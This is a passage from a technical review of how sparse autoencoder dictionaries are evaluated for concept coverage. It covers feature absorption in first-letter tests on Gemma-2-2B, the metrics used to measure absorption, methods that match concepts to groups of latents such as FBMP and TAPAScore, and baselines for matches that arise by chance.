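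The 0.917 is closer to a coverage score, since it uses the best latent whatever its description. It's a little below the linear probe's score, so for most concepts some latent came fairly close to what can be read from the activations. But counting words did almost as well without a language model, which suggests that many of the concepts were easy to spot from vocabulary. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a latent could also be selected for responding to the difference in style rather than to the concept. The harder negatives in the evaluation set would catch some of these cases, since GPT-4o mini wrote them too.

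When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% were positive, the methods' ranking by F1 stayed much the same. This test is more realistic than one with balanced classes, which hides false alarms for rare concepts. However, a concept list drawn from a dictionary's own descriptions is unlikely to include concepts the dictionary lacks.

### What an average score hides

Most of these tests use few concepts compared with the number of latents. At $k=1$, SAEBench's 35 tasks use at most 35 latents, or about 0.05% of a dictionary with 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that reliable labels exist for only a small part of what a language model represents. Most existing labels are for broad properties, such as the language of a text or the profession of its subject. A dictionary could do well on all 35 tasks without having a latent for any London borough.

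The published score is also usually an average over datasets, so it has the same drawback as an average F1. With balanced classes, an accuracy of 0.763 could come from mediocre latents for every concept, or from perfect latents for 53% of the concepts and no latent better than guessing for the rest. Telling these cases apart requires scores for individual concepts.

The score for a single concept is an average over texts, so a latent that catches 95% of the positive cases gets the same recall whether the 5% it misses are scattered at random or all contain the same word.

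## The first-letter test and latents with hidden exceptions

Some latents miss one particular word every time. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found such latents in *A is for Absorption* (2024; final version at NeurIPS 2025) by searching dictionaries for latents that matched 26 spelling concepts, from "starts with A" to "starts with Z". Each letter had one or two latents that clearly stood out, but these failed to activate on some words starting with that letter, for no apparent reason.

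Spelling makes a good test because the labels are certain. A program can read the first letter of every token in the vocabulary, so a latent's errors can't be blamed on mislabelled examples. A language model receives each token as a single unit and has to learn which letters are in it. Gemma-2-2B names the first letter accurately however long the token is, although its spelling of whole tokens gets worse with length. So when a latent fails to activate on a word that starts with S, the reason can't be that the model hasn't learned the word's first letter.

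### Finding and scoring 26 latents

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put each token made of English letters into a prompt that gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asks about the new token. Record the activation on that token.
2. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and keep the other 20% for testing.
3. For each letter, choose the latent whose encoder vector has the highest cosine similarity with the probe.
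4. Measure the latent's precision, recall and F1 on the test tokens.

Choosing the latents by k-sparse probing with $k=1$ gave nearly identical results.

Chanin and colleagues ran the test on the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No dictionary matched the linear probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The latents for Z did best at the lowest L0, while those for some other letters did best at around 30 to 50, so no single dictionary is likely to be best for all 26 letters.

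### The missing word "short"

In one layer 3 dictionary with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe and the model both identify its first letter correctly.

Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" instead, responding to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent does on other words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main latent does on those words.

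To find out whether the model uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the model's score (logit) for the correct letter and the sum runs over the other 25. Removing the "short" latent lowered $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. They then repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from the "short" latent, and the effect disappeared. So on this word, the model's knowledge of the first letter depends on the latent for "short".

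Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. A latent for a general concept does not activate on some examples of that concept, and on those examples a more specific latent carries the general concept's direction as well as its own.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

A dictionary with one latent for "starts with S" and one for "snake" shows why this happens. Let $s$ and $n$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for the two features. The activation is $s$ on an ordinary S-word and $s + n$ on "snake". In their proof, Chanin and colleagues give the two latents these weights, where $\delta$ can be anything from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

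| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $s - \delta n$ | $s$ |
| "Snake" | $n$ | $n + \delta s$ |

On an ordinary S-word, the first latent has an activation of 1, the second has 0, and the reconstruction is $s$. On "snake", the first has $1-\delta$ and the second has 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (n + \delta s) = s + n$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the activations on "snake" add up to $2 - \delta$. If "snake" has probability $q$ and the other S-words have probability $r$, the average L1 penalty from the two latents is proportional to

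$$r + q(2-\delta)$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Training therefore favours $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent is silent on "snake". Suppose 500 of 10,000 tokens start with S and 10 of those are "snake". Full absorption lowers the total activation from 510 to 500. That is a small saving, but it costs nothing in reconstruction.

The proof lets decoder vectors have any length, but many dictionaries fix it at 1. With the length fixed, the "snake" latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the total activation on "snake" falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1. Absorption therefore still lowers the sparsity penalty. It also helps in TopK dictionaries, which don't penalize the sum, because it frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a BatchTopK dictionary on artificial data.

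The saving depends on one concept implying the other. If the "snake" feature sometimes occurred without $s$, the "snake" latent would add an $s$ that wasn't there, and the reconstruction error would rise. In a toy dataset with four independent features, a dictionary with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. When Chanin and colleagues changed the data so that one feature occurred only alongside a second, the first feature's latent absorbed the second feature's direction.

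Absorption can also be partial. When the more specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both. In another version, the strength of the general feature varied. Its latent activated at 0.22 when both features were at full strength and did not activate when the general feature dropped to 0.75.

A direction match based on decoder vectors cannot detect these exceptions. In the proof, the decoder vector of the "starts with S" latent is exactly $s$ whatever $\delta$ is, so the match is perfect. An explanation match would probably miss the exceptions too, because the latent's strongest firings are all on words that start with S. Only a check of recall, preferably word by word, reveals them.

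### How splitting differs

Feature splitting also leaves a concept without a single complete latent, but the pieces are easier to recognise. A layer-0 dictionary has one latent for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another for those that start with capital "L". Each has an obvious meaning, and together they cover the letter. Chanin and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a problem, since a user may prefer the finer distinction.

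Chanin and colleagues detect this kind of split by training k-sparse probes for a letter with $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. They count an additional latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, every latent after the first raises it by less than 0.01. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

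The same test barely detects absorption. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with S and the main latent fires on 950 of them and on no other tokens, for an F1 of 0.974. Adding a "snake" latent that recovers three of the missed tokens raises F1 to 0.976. The exceptions are spread over many latents, each covering a word or two, so the curve looks as flat as it would for a letter with one good latent.

Splitting can also have a cause that does not involve one concept implying another. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider features that need more than one dimension, such as the months of the year, which Mistral-7B arranges in a ring. They prove that if a feature fills part of a $d$-dimensional space and only $k < d$ latents may be active for it, then keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ takes at least

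$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $t$ is the feature's strength and $C$ is a constant. For a two-dimensional feature and one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. No single latent could cover "month" completely in such a dictionary, however well it was trained.

### Two ways to measure absorption

Chanin and colleagues built their metric to prove that absorption happens, so they made it strict:

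1. Find the main latents for a letter, which means the best latent plus any others that the splitting test adds.
2. Find the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200 for a letter, take a random 200.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much removing each latent would lower $m$. The estimate uses integrated gradients, which is quicker than removing the latents one at a time.
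4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues expect it to underestimate absorption, because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words on which absorption is spread across several latents.

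It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, and removing a latent from the original word no longer changes anything. Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced the causal step when they added absorption to SAEBench. Their version measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction $p$ (scaled to length 1). Write $M$ for the contribution of the main latents and $A$ for that of the other latents that point the same way:

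$$M = \sum_{j \in \text{main}} z_j\, d_j \cdot p \qquad\qquad A = \sum_{j \in \text{others}} z_j\, d_j \cdot p$$

For each test token, the procedure is:

1. Check that the probe classifies the token correctly. If not, leave it out.
2. Check that the main latents supply less than the whole amount present in the activation, so that $M < x \cdot p$.
3. Check that the other latents supply at least a set share of that amount, so that $A/(x \cdot p) \ge \tau$.
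4. If the token passes every check, give it a score of $A/(A+M)$. If it fails the second or third, give it 0.

The published score is the average over tokens, often subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. Optional settings limit how many latents can count towards $A$ and how closely they must align with the probe, but Karvonen and colleagues list values that switch these limits off. They also set $\tau$ to 0.

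The two metrics can give different results for the same word. Suppose $x \cdot p$ is 10, the main latent supplies 6, and twenty other latents supply 0.1 each. The SAEBench score is $2/(2+6) = 0.25$. Under the original metric, there is no absorption because the main latent fired. The two sets of figures below therefore can't be compared directly.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries, ReLU dictionaries they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates varied considerably between letters, with no obvious pattern by layer.

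Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. In Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the rate for Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 with a width of about 16,000 fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. SAEBench shows the same trend with L0. Its absorption scores also got worse for every design as width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka.

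The effect of width makes sense if absorption requires a more specific latent. A dictionary too narrow to have a "snake" latent has to use its "starts with S" latent for that word. So the extra latents that let a wide dictionary cover rarer concepts can reduce its coverage of general ones.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this damage can reverse in wider dictionaries. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In a dictionary with 512 latents, the latent for words that begin with "a" fired on 96% of words that begin with "ab". In one with 2,048 latents, it fired on 24%, and there was a separate "ab" latent whose decoder direction included part of the "a" direction. The F1 for "a" rose again at the largest widths.

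The narrower dictionaries in that comparison also had fewer active latents, 32 per text compared with 128 in the widest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the narrow dictionaries as many active latents as the wide ones, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. That fits the lower absorption at high L0 in Gemma-2-2B, but the letter latents there also had more false alarms at high L0. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the width and L0 isn't enough to solve the problem.

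### The Matryoshka result

Changing the training objective has worked better. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compares dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The smallest of the nested dictionaries in this Matryoshka design has 2,048 latents. If "starts with S" is among them and "snake" is not, the small dictionary has to reconstruct the first letter of "snake" without the "snake" latent. If the "starts with S" latent didn't fire, reconstruction error would rise, so the model could no longer gain sparsity without added error, as it does in the proof. This protection doesn't apply when both latents are in the same nested group, which may be why some absorption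 remains.

The Matryoshka dictionary explained two points less variance than the BatchTopK one and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, putting its reconstruction back into the model harmed the model's predictions about as little as the BatchTopK reconstruction did. The Matryoshka dictionary is still the better choice for anyone who needs latents for general concepts.

The comparison used SAEBench's evaluations. If the BatchTopK figure of 0.49 is SAEBench's average score, it includes many words on which the main letter latent fired but supplied only part of the direction. The figure doesn't mean that the letter latents failed to fire on half the words.

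### Does the projection metric over-report?

Dvořák argues that it can, at least for concepts other than letters, and applies both metrics to the concept "is capitalized". A version of the projection metric found absorption in 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% when it used a random direction instead of the probe's. The ablation metric found none in 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B and 273 on Gemma-2-9B.

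Gemma-2-9B judged capitalisation with 91% accuracy, so failure at the task doesn't explain the zero. The ablation metric also still worked at that layer, where it gave a rate of 0.045 for spelling. It still found some absorption when kubadvorak corrupted the examples in the spelling prompts until accuracy fell to about 90%. The post's explanation is that the dictionary spreads such a common concept over several latents, so one of them may contribute most along the probe's direction without the model relying on it in particular.

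This evidence is limited because the 95% intervals for the 12% and the 3% overlap slightly, capitalisation was the only concept outside spelling with enough examples, and all the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope. The post's projection metric also counts a case only if a single latent dominates, whereas SAEBench's settings allow any number of latents to contribute. So the test doesn't show how far off SAEBench's own scores are.

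SAEBench's formula could inflate these scores. Unrelated latents overlap slightly with the probe's direction by chance, and because $A$ includes only positive contributions, these overlaps add up instead of cancelling. If this were the main cause of high scores, they should rise with L0, as more latents fire, but they fall. The Matryoshka dictionary also scored only 0.05 at the same L0 as the BatchTopK one. Chance overlap can't easily explain most of a gap that large, though it could matter for a score of 0.05 or 0.1.

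The ablation metric also has a weakness, because a low rate can mean that the model is bad at the task. In Dvořák's spelling tests, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection rate stayed near 0.60. Chanin's 2026 audit of SAEBench could have helped settle which metric to trust, but it left out absorption on the grounds that the metric diagnoses a specific failure and doesn't measure general quality.

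The metrics differ on whether another latent has taken over, but this matters less for coverage. If the capitalisation latent doesn't fire on a capitalised word, coverage of that word is missing either way, and plain recall shows this without assuming a cause.

### Concepts other than letters

Letters could be a special case, because every word has a first letter and any latent for a single word could absorb that word's first-letter feature. There is less evidence from other concepts, but it also suggests that absorption occurs.

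The Matryoshka paper gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had a "Lily" latent too, but its latent for female names also fired on "Lily".

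Dalili and Mahdavi extended the absorption test to families of concepts in GPT-2. Their dictionary replaces each decoder vector with a small group of vectors that switch on together. It showed less absorption than an ordinary SAE on the same budget but reconstructed the activations less well. Peng and colleagues tested hierarchies of prefixes, place names and species. Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest dictionary widths at every level of all three hierarchies, so general and specific concepts can have good latents in the same dictionary.

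It's harder to predict which concepts absorption will affect. *HiPACE* (2026) tried to predict how much absorption would occur in each of 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, using a threshold calculated from the geometry of the model's activations. The threshold failed to predict absorption in a test whose rules had been fixed in advance, and it failed again in a replication on another model. *HiPACE* measured absorption as the share of a family's examples on which the family's most common top latent was the strongest, so the result provides little evidence about exceptions of the "short" kind.

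All of these tests start from a labelled concept. *looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests detecting absorption without labels, using a second dictionary trained on the same layer. Absorption would show up as an asymmetry when latents are removed. If the "snake" latent has absorbed "starts with S", removing it should affect the second dictionary's latents for both concepts, while removing the "starts with S" latent should affect only one of them.

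### A covered concept with predictable gaps

A latent with absorbed exceptions would still count as coverage under most rules. Latent 6510, with an F1 of 0.81, passes even the strict threshold of 0.8 that Makelov and colleagues mostly used. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a first letter as represented if F1 is above 0.4, and a latent with perfect precision can pass that threshold while missing almost three quarters of the letter's words.

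The average recall also depends on how the test weights the words. The first-letter test counts each token in the vocabulary once. A word can be absorbed only if it has its own latent, and the search on Claude 3 Sonnet found that common concepts are the most likely to have latents, so absorbed words are probably more frequent than average. If 50 of 1,000 S-words are absorbed, recall over the vocabulary is 0.95. If each of those 50 is five times as frequent as each other S-word, recall in running text is 950/1,200, or 0.79.

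The gaps affect interventions too. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B gives for a word by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and activating the latent for another letter. On average this worked fairly well with the best dictionaries in layers 7 to 9, but for individual words the edit sometimes succeeded completely and sometimes had no effect. Turning off the "starts with S" latent changes nothing on "short", because the latent is already off.

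Exceptions like these are worse than random errors for anyone using a latent as a detector. A latent that misses a random 5% of cases will soon fire if the same behaviour is repeated, but if the missed cases are all ones that a more specific latent has absorbed, it can miss the behaviour every time. Chanin and colleagues give bias and deceptive behaviour as examples of concepts that a latent would need to track without such gaps. A coverage test can check for these gaps by reporting recall separately for each subtype of a concept, starting with the subtypes that have their own latents.

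## Matching a concept to a group of latents

The "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", but another latent in the same dictionary does. A matching rule that allows groups of latents would count the two together. It would also help with ordinary splitting, where each narrow latent has low recall on its own.

Klotz and colleagues also point out in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that a dictionary might represent "striped belly", an attribute of some birds, with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Neither latent would have a high F1 for the attribute, although the two together may be enough to detect it.

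### Joining latents by OR or by AND

An OR group fires when any of its latents fires, and an AND group fires only when all of them do. Suppose 20 of 100 bird photos show a striped belly. The stripe latent fires on those 20 and on 15 photos with stripes elsewhere on the bird. The belly latent fires on the 80 photos where the belly is visible, including all 20 striped-belly photos and 12 of the 15 with stripes elsewhere.

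| Rule | Photos it fires on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe latent alone | 35 | 0.73 |
| Belly latent alone | 80 | 0.40 |
| Either latent (OR) | 83 | 0.39 |
| Both latents (AND) | 32 | 0.77 |

Combining the two latents with OR makes the match much worse. AND improves it only slightly, because a bird with striped wings and a plain belly activates both latents.

The members of an OR group need high precision, as in board reconstruction for chess, because the group keeps all their false positives. An AND group misses every case that any member misses, so its members need high recall. Klotz and colleagues use OR, which suits a concept divided into subtypes but doesn't suit their example of the striped belly.

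Zhang and colleagues rank latents by F1 and combine the top few with AND, requiring them all to fire together. With a ReLU dictionary for the vision model DINOv3, combining five latents raised the F1 for pictures of tench (a fish) from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star Yelp reviews, combining three latents raised it from 0.541 to 0.590. In very sparse dictionaries, adding latents typically lowered F1, because the latents covered different parts of the concept and few examples activated all of them.

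Whether a concept needs a group can also depend on the dictionary's design. With ReLU dictionaries, a group scored best for 13 of the 15 concepts that Zhang and colleagues tested. When they included TopK dictionaries in the comparison, a single TopK latent scored best for 12 of the 15. A TopK latent fires only if its activation is among the k largest, so the other latents affect when it fires even though they are not part of the match.

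### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

The procedure of Klotz and colleagues, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), builds an OR group one latent at a time. It treats each latent as simply on or off for each image:

1. Start with an empty group and mark all the positive examples as unexplained.
2. Score every latent against the unexplained examples and pick the best one.
3. Join its firings to the group's by OR.
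4. Remove the examples it fires on from the unexplained ones.
5. Compute the group's F1 against the full labels. If the new latent has not raised it, leave that latent out and stop.
6. Otherwise keep the latent and return to step 2, unless the group has reached its maximum size.

The score in step 2 is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. It equals F1 at $\beta = 1$ and gives precision more weight at smaller values. Klotz and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$, because a later latent can add missed cases to an OR group but can never remove a false alarm.

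As an example, we apply the procedure to ten photos. Photos 1 to 6 show a striped belly. Latent U might respond to fine brown streaks and latent W to bold black bars.

| Latent | Fires on photos | F1 | $F_{0.5}$, round 1 | $F_{0.5}$, round 2 | $F_{0.5}$, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | **0.83** | 0 | 0 |
| V | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0 |
| W | 4, 5, 7 | 0.44 | 0.56 | **0.67** | 0 |
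| X | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.26 | **0.29** |

In round 1, U has the highest $F_{0.5}$, so it enters the group, which then has an F1 of 0.67. Photos 4, 5 and 6 remain unexplained. In round 2, photos 1 to 3 count against any latent that fires on them, so V's score drops sharply. W has the highest score and joins the group, which now fires on photos 1 to 5 and 7, for an F1 of 0.83. Only X fires on the remaining photo, photo 6, but adding X would make the group fire on all ten photos and lower F1 to 0.75, so the procedure stops with U and W.

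One-to-one matching would have chosen V, with an F1 of 0.77. Taking the two latents with the best individual scores gives U and V, which together fire on the same photos as V alone. FBMP with $\beta = 1$ also starts with V and then adds no other latent.

The overall score, MATCHScore, is the average F1 of the groups over all the concepts on the list. (The paper prints its formula with AND, but the algorithm and the later tests use OR. AND would give U and W a score of zero, since they never fire on the same photo.)

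### Results on birds and everyday objects

Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries with 128 to 4,096 latents on image embeddings, each of which summarises a whole picture in one vector. The embeddings came from DINOv2 and from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. One concept list had 312 attributes from CUB, a collection of photos of 200 bird species, and the other had the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They subtracted the score of an untrained dictionary of the same width from each MATCHScore, because untrained dictionaries also match better as they get wider.

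Groups of up to three latents beat the best single latent for all four designs tested (TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU), on both lists and with both image models. The gain was especially large for bird attributes with DINOv2, where single latents scored low at every width.

Choosing latents that complement each other raised the score substantially. For a Matryoshka dictionary with 2,048 latents trained on COCO, FBMP scored 0.40 with a limit of ten latents per group. Taking the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores gave only 0.16.

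The effect of width varied with the list. On COCO, scores mostly rose with width and then levelled off. On birds with CLIP, Matryoshka dictionaries did best at 256 latents, BatchTopK at 512, TopK at 2,048 and JumpReLU at 4,096. For Matryoshka and BatchTopK, reconstruction of unseen bird photos also got worse as width grew, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. So matching may have declined at larger widths because the set of training photos was limited.

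Every design scored well below linear probes on the bird attributes. As with the chess dictionaries, part of this gap may come from the matching rule, which also ignores how strongly the latents fire. Using firing strength is not enough to close the gap, since a procedure that used it scored near zero on birds, though it came close to FBMP on COCO in small and medium dictionaries.

Some of the labels are also questionable. Three of the four photos that most strongly activated the group for "orange upperparts" had negative labels, because the orange was on the birds' underparts. The group detected orange but didn't distinguish upperparts from underparts.

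### Editing one attribute at a time

A group can match a label by detecting something that usually accompanies the concept. One COCO latent matched "sports ball", but its top four pictures were all related to tennis, and one of them had no visible ball.

To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In the 2,933 bird pairs, one attribute replaces another, such as a spotted breast in place of a plain one. In the 2,534 COCO pairs, one kind of object disappears from the scene. For each pair, the response of a group $I$ is

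$$\delta = \max_{i \in I} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i$$

where $z_i$ and $\hat{z}_i$ are 1 if latent $i$ fires before and after the edit, and 0 if it does not. The response is therefore 1 if the edit turns the group on, −1 if it turns the group off, and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ for the attributes that the edits add and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ for those they remove. The final score is

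$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Suppose 100 edits change a plain belly to a striped one. The "striped" group turns on in 60 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. The "plain" group turns off in 40 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.30. The TAPAScore is the difference, 0.85, out of a maximum of 2. On COCO the maximum is 1, because the edits there only remove things.

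Wider dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. The clearest case was TopK on birds with CLIP, where the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO with CLIP, TAPAScore rose with the matching score up to about 512 to 1,024 latents, then declined for BatchTopK and TopK. For JumpReLU, it declined only at 4,096. Across all the COCO dictionaries, a group's matching score was almost uncorrelated with its TAPAScore, while on birds the correlation was positive.

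One possible explanation is that wide dictionaries have latents for particular species or scenes. If every bird of some species has a striped belly, a latent for that species precisely matches part of the attribute, but painting stripes on a bird of another species won't turn it on. Large groups could also be harder to turn off, since one active latent keeps an OR group on. But group size can't be the whole explanation, because single latents also responded less well in some of the wider dictionaries.

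The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka dictionaries for that model responded best to the bird edits at the largest widths. Klotz and colleagues estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs that passed the automatic check are faulty. Groups for attributes that the edits should not have affected still changed in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but such changes make small differences in the bird scores hard to interpret.

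*Beyond a Bag of Features* reports a similar experiment on text. It compares the latents that fire on a noun alone ("shovel") with those that fire on the same noun after up to five adjectives ("yellow shovel"). Adding adjectives typically turned off 20% to 60% of the latents that had fired on the noun alone. Matryoshka dictionaries showed the same trend, so absorption is probably not the main cause.

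When latents stop firing, AND groups are affected more than OR groups. If each of three latents has an independent 70% chance of still firing, an OR group fires 97% of the time and an AND group only 34%.

### Building a concept's direction from several latents

Groups can also match by direction, which is what the coverage measure of Rocchi and colleagues tests. They take the concept directions from concept bottleneck models trained on 168 bird attributes or 3,545 ImageNet concepts. For each concept direction $v_i$, they find the weights

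$$\alpha_i = \arg\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \Big\lVert v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j d_j \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j$$

The weights can't be negative, because a latent can add its decoder direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. The second term favours small weights and few latents, without setting a firm limit on their number. Coverage is then the share of the concepts' squared length that the mixtures recover:

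$$\text{Cov} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \sum_j \alpha_{ij} d_j \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert_2^2}$$

This quantity differs from coverage based on F1. It can be high even when no single latent matches the concept, as in the example from Makelov and colleagues where two latents add up to the vector for a name.

These are the results for TopK dictionaries on DINOv2, with about 0.5% of latents active on each picture:

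| Width | Coverage, birds | F1, birds | Coverage, ImageNet | F1, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.07 | 0.126 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 1,536 | 0.14 | 0.124 | 0.010 | 0.151 |
| 3,072 | 0.38 | 0.121 | 0.048 | 0.149 |
| 6,144 | 0.80 | 0.117 | 0.702 | 0.147 |

To compute F1, each latent is first paired with the concept whose activations it correlates with most. F1 then measures how well the 20 most active latents on a picture identify that picture's 20 strongest concepts. As the dictionary widens, coverage rises greatly while F1 barely changes.

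Sparsity has a similar effect. At a width of 3,072, raising the target share of active latents from 0.12% to 10% increased coverage from 0.08 to 0.84 on birds and from 0.01 to 0.92 on ImageNet. F1 fell slightly on both. (The paper's text says that F1 improves substantially with more active latents, but on birds its tables show a decline for all three image models.)

Much of the rise with width could be due to geometry, since enough random directions can be combined into almost any vector. In $n$ dimensions, well over $2n$ random directions are almost always enough, and the widest dictionary in the table has $8n$. Trained directions are less spread out than random ones, which may explain why the untrained dictionaries in the same study had much higher coverage. Rocchi and colleagues suggest a width of about twice the number of dimensions.

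### When a group is too large to count

OR groups have the same weakness. If a dictionary has a latent for each individual photo, some group of latents will match any label perfectly, including a random one. Zhang and colleagues count the possible groups of up to $k$ latents in a dictionary of width $m$ as

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{m}{j}$$

A dictionary with 4,096 latents has 4,096 candidates for a one-to-one match and about 11.4 billion groups of up to three. FBMP tries only a tiny fraction of these groups, but it still has far more ways than one-to-one matching to fit a label by accident.

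The simplest protection is to limit group size. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group in a TopK dictionary, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. They suggest that a dictionary hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten latents. They set the default limit at three because scores hardly improved beyond that.

A group of five latents is a reasonable match for an attribute with 500 positive photos, but for an attribute with six, the group may fit little more than those particular photos. MATCHScore also uses the same labels to choose a group and to score it, which inflates the score. Subtracting an untrained dictionary's score removes some of this inflation, but scoring the group on new photos would be a more direct check.

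Another check is to run the procedure on a meaningless but realistic label. For birds, one could choose 20 species at random and mark all their photos as positive. A dictionary with a good latent for every species would match this label almost perfectly with 20 latents. If a real attribute found in 20 species needs about as many latents, the dictionary has probably learned the species rather than the attribute.

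Even a small group of latents can match a concept the dictionary never learned. Zhang and colleagues left the tench class out of a dictionary's training data and found that combinations of latents learned from the other classes could still partly detect it. So a group match is better evidence that the latents can describe a concept than that the dictionary has learned it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set a stricter standard. Their ideal dictionary has exactly one latent per concept, and they treat several latents for the same concept as redundant. The pair U and W would be a flaw by that standard but is a good match under FBMP. The disagreement depends partly on how finely the list divides concepts. If the list had separate entries for fine streaks and bold bars, U and W could each match one, and neither would be redundant.

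## How much coverage an untrained dictionary gets by chance

A dictionary can match a concept by chance, without having learned it. Under every matching rule described so far, researchers search the whole dictionary and report only the best match, and the best of many random scores tends to be high. A coverage figure therefore needs to be compared with that of a random dictionary of the same size.

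### The best of many latents

Suppose a latent with no connection to a concept still has a chance $p$ of passing the test. If the $m$ latents in a dictionary pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

With $p$ = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Width | Chance of a false match for one concept | Expected false matches on a list of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10% | 10 |
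| 16,384 | 81% | 81 |
| 65,536 | 99.9% | nearly 100 |

Real latents aren't independent, because many of them overlap. If the 16,384 latents came in groups of 16 near-copies, they would behave like 1,024 independent latents, and the chance would drop back to about 10%. The chance can't exceed $mp$, no matter how the latents depend on one another. For 1,024 latents, $mp$ is 10.2%, so the 10% estimate could be too high but is at most slightly too low.

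The value of $p$ depends heavily on how strict the test is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pictures show a concept, and each latent fires on 20 pictures at random. To reach an F1 of 0.2, a latent must fire on four of the pictures that show the concept. An F1 of 0.25 requires five, and an F1 of 0.5 requires ten.

| F1 required | One latent | Best of 1,024 | Best of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 in 2,200 | 38% | over 99.9% |
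| 0.25 | 1 in 41,000 | 2% | 33% |
| 0.50 | under 1 in a trillion | negligible | negligible |

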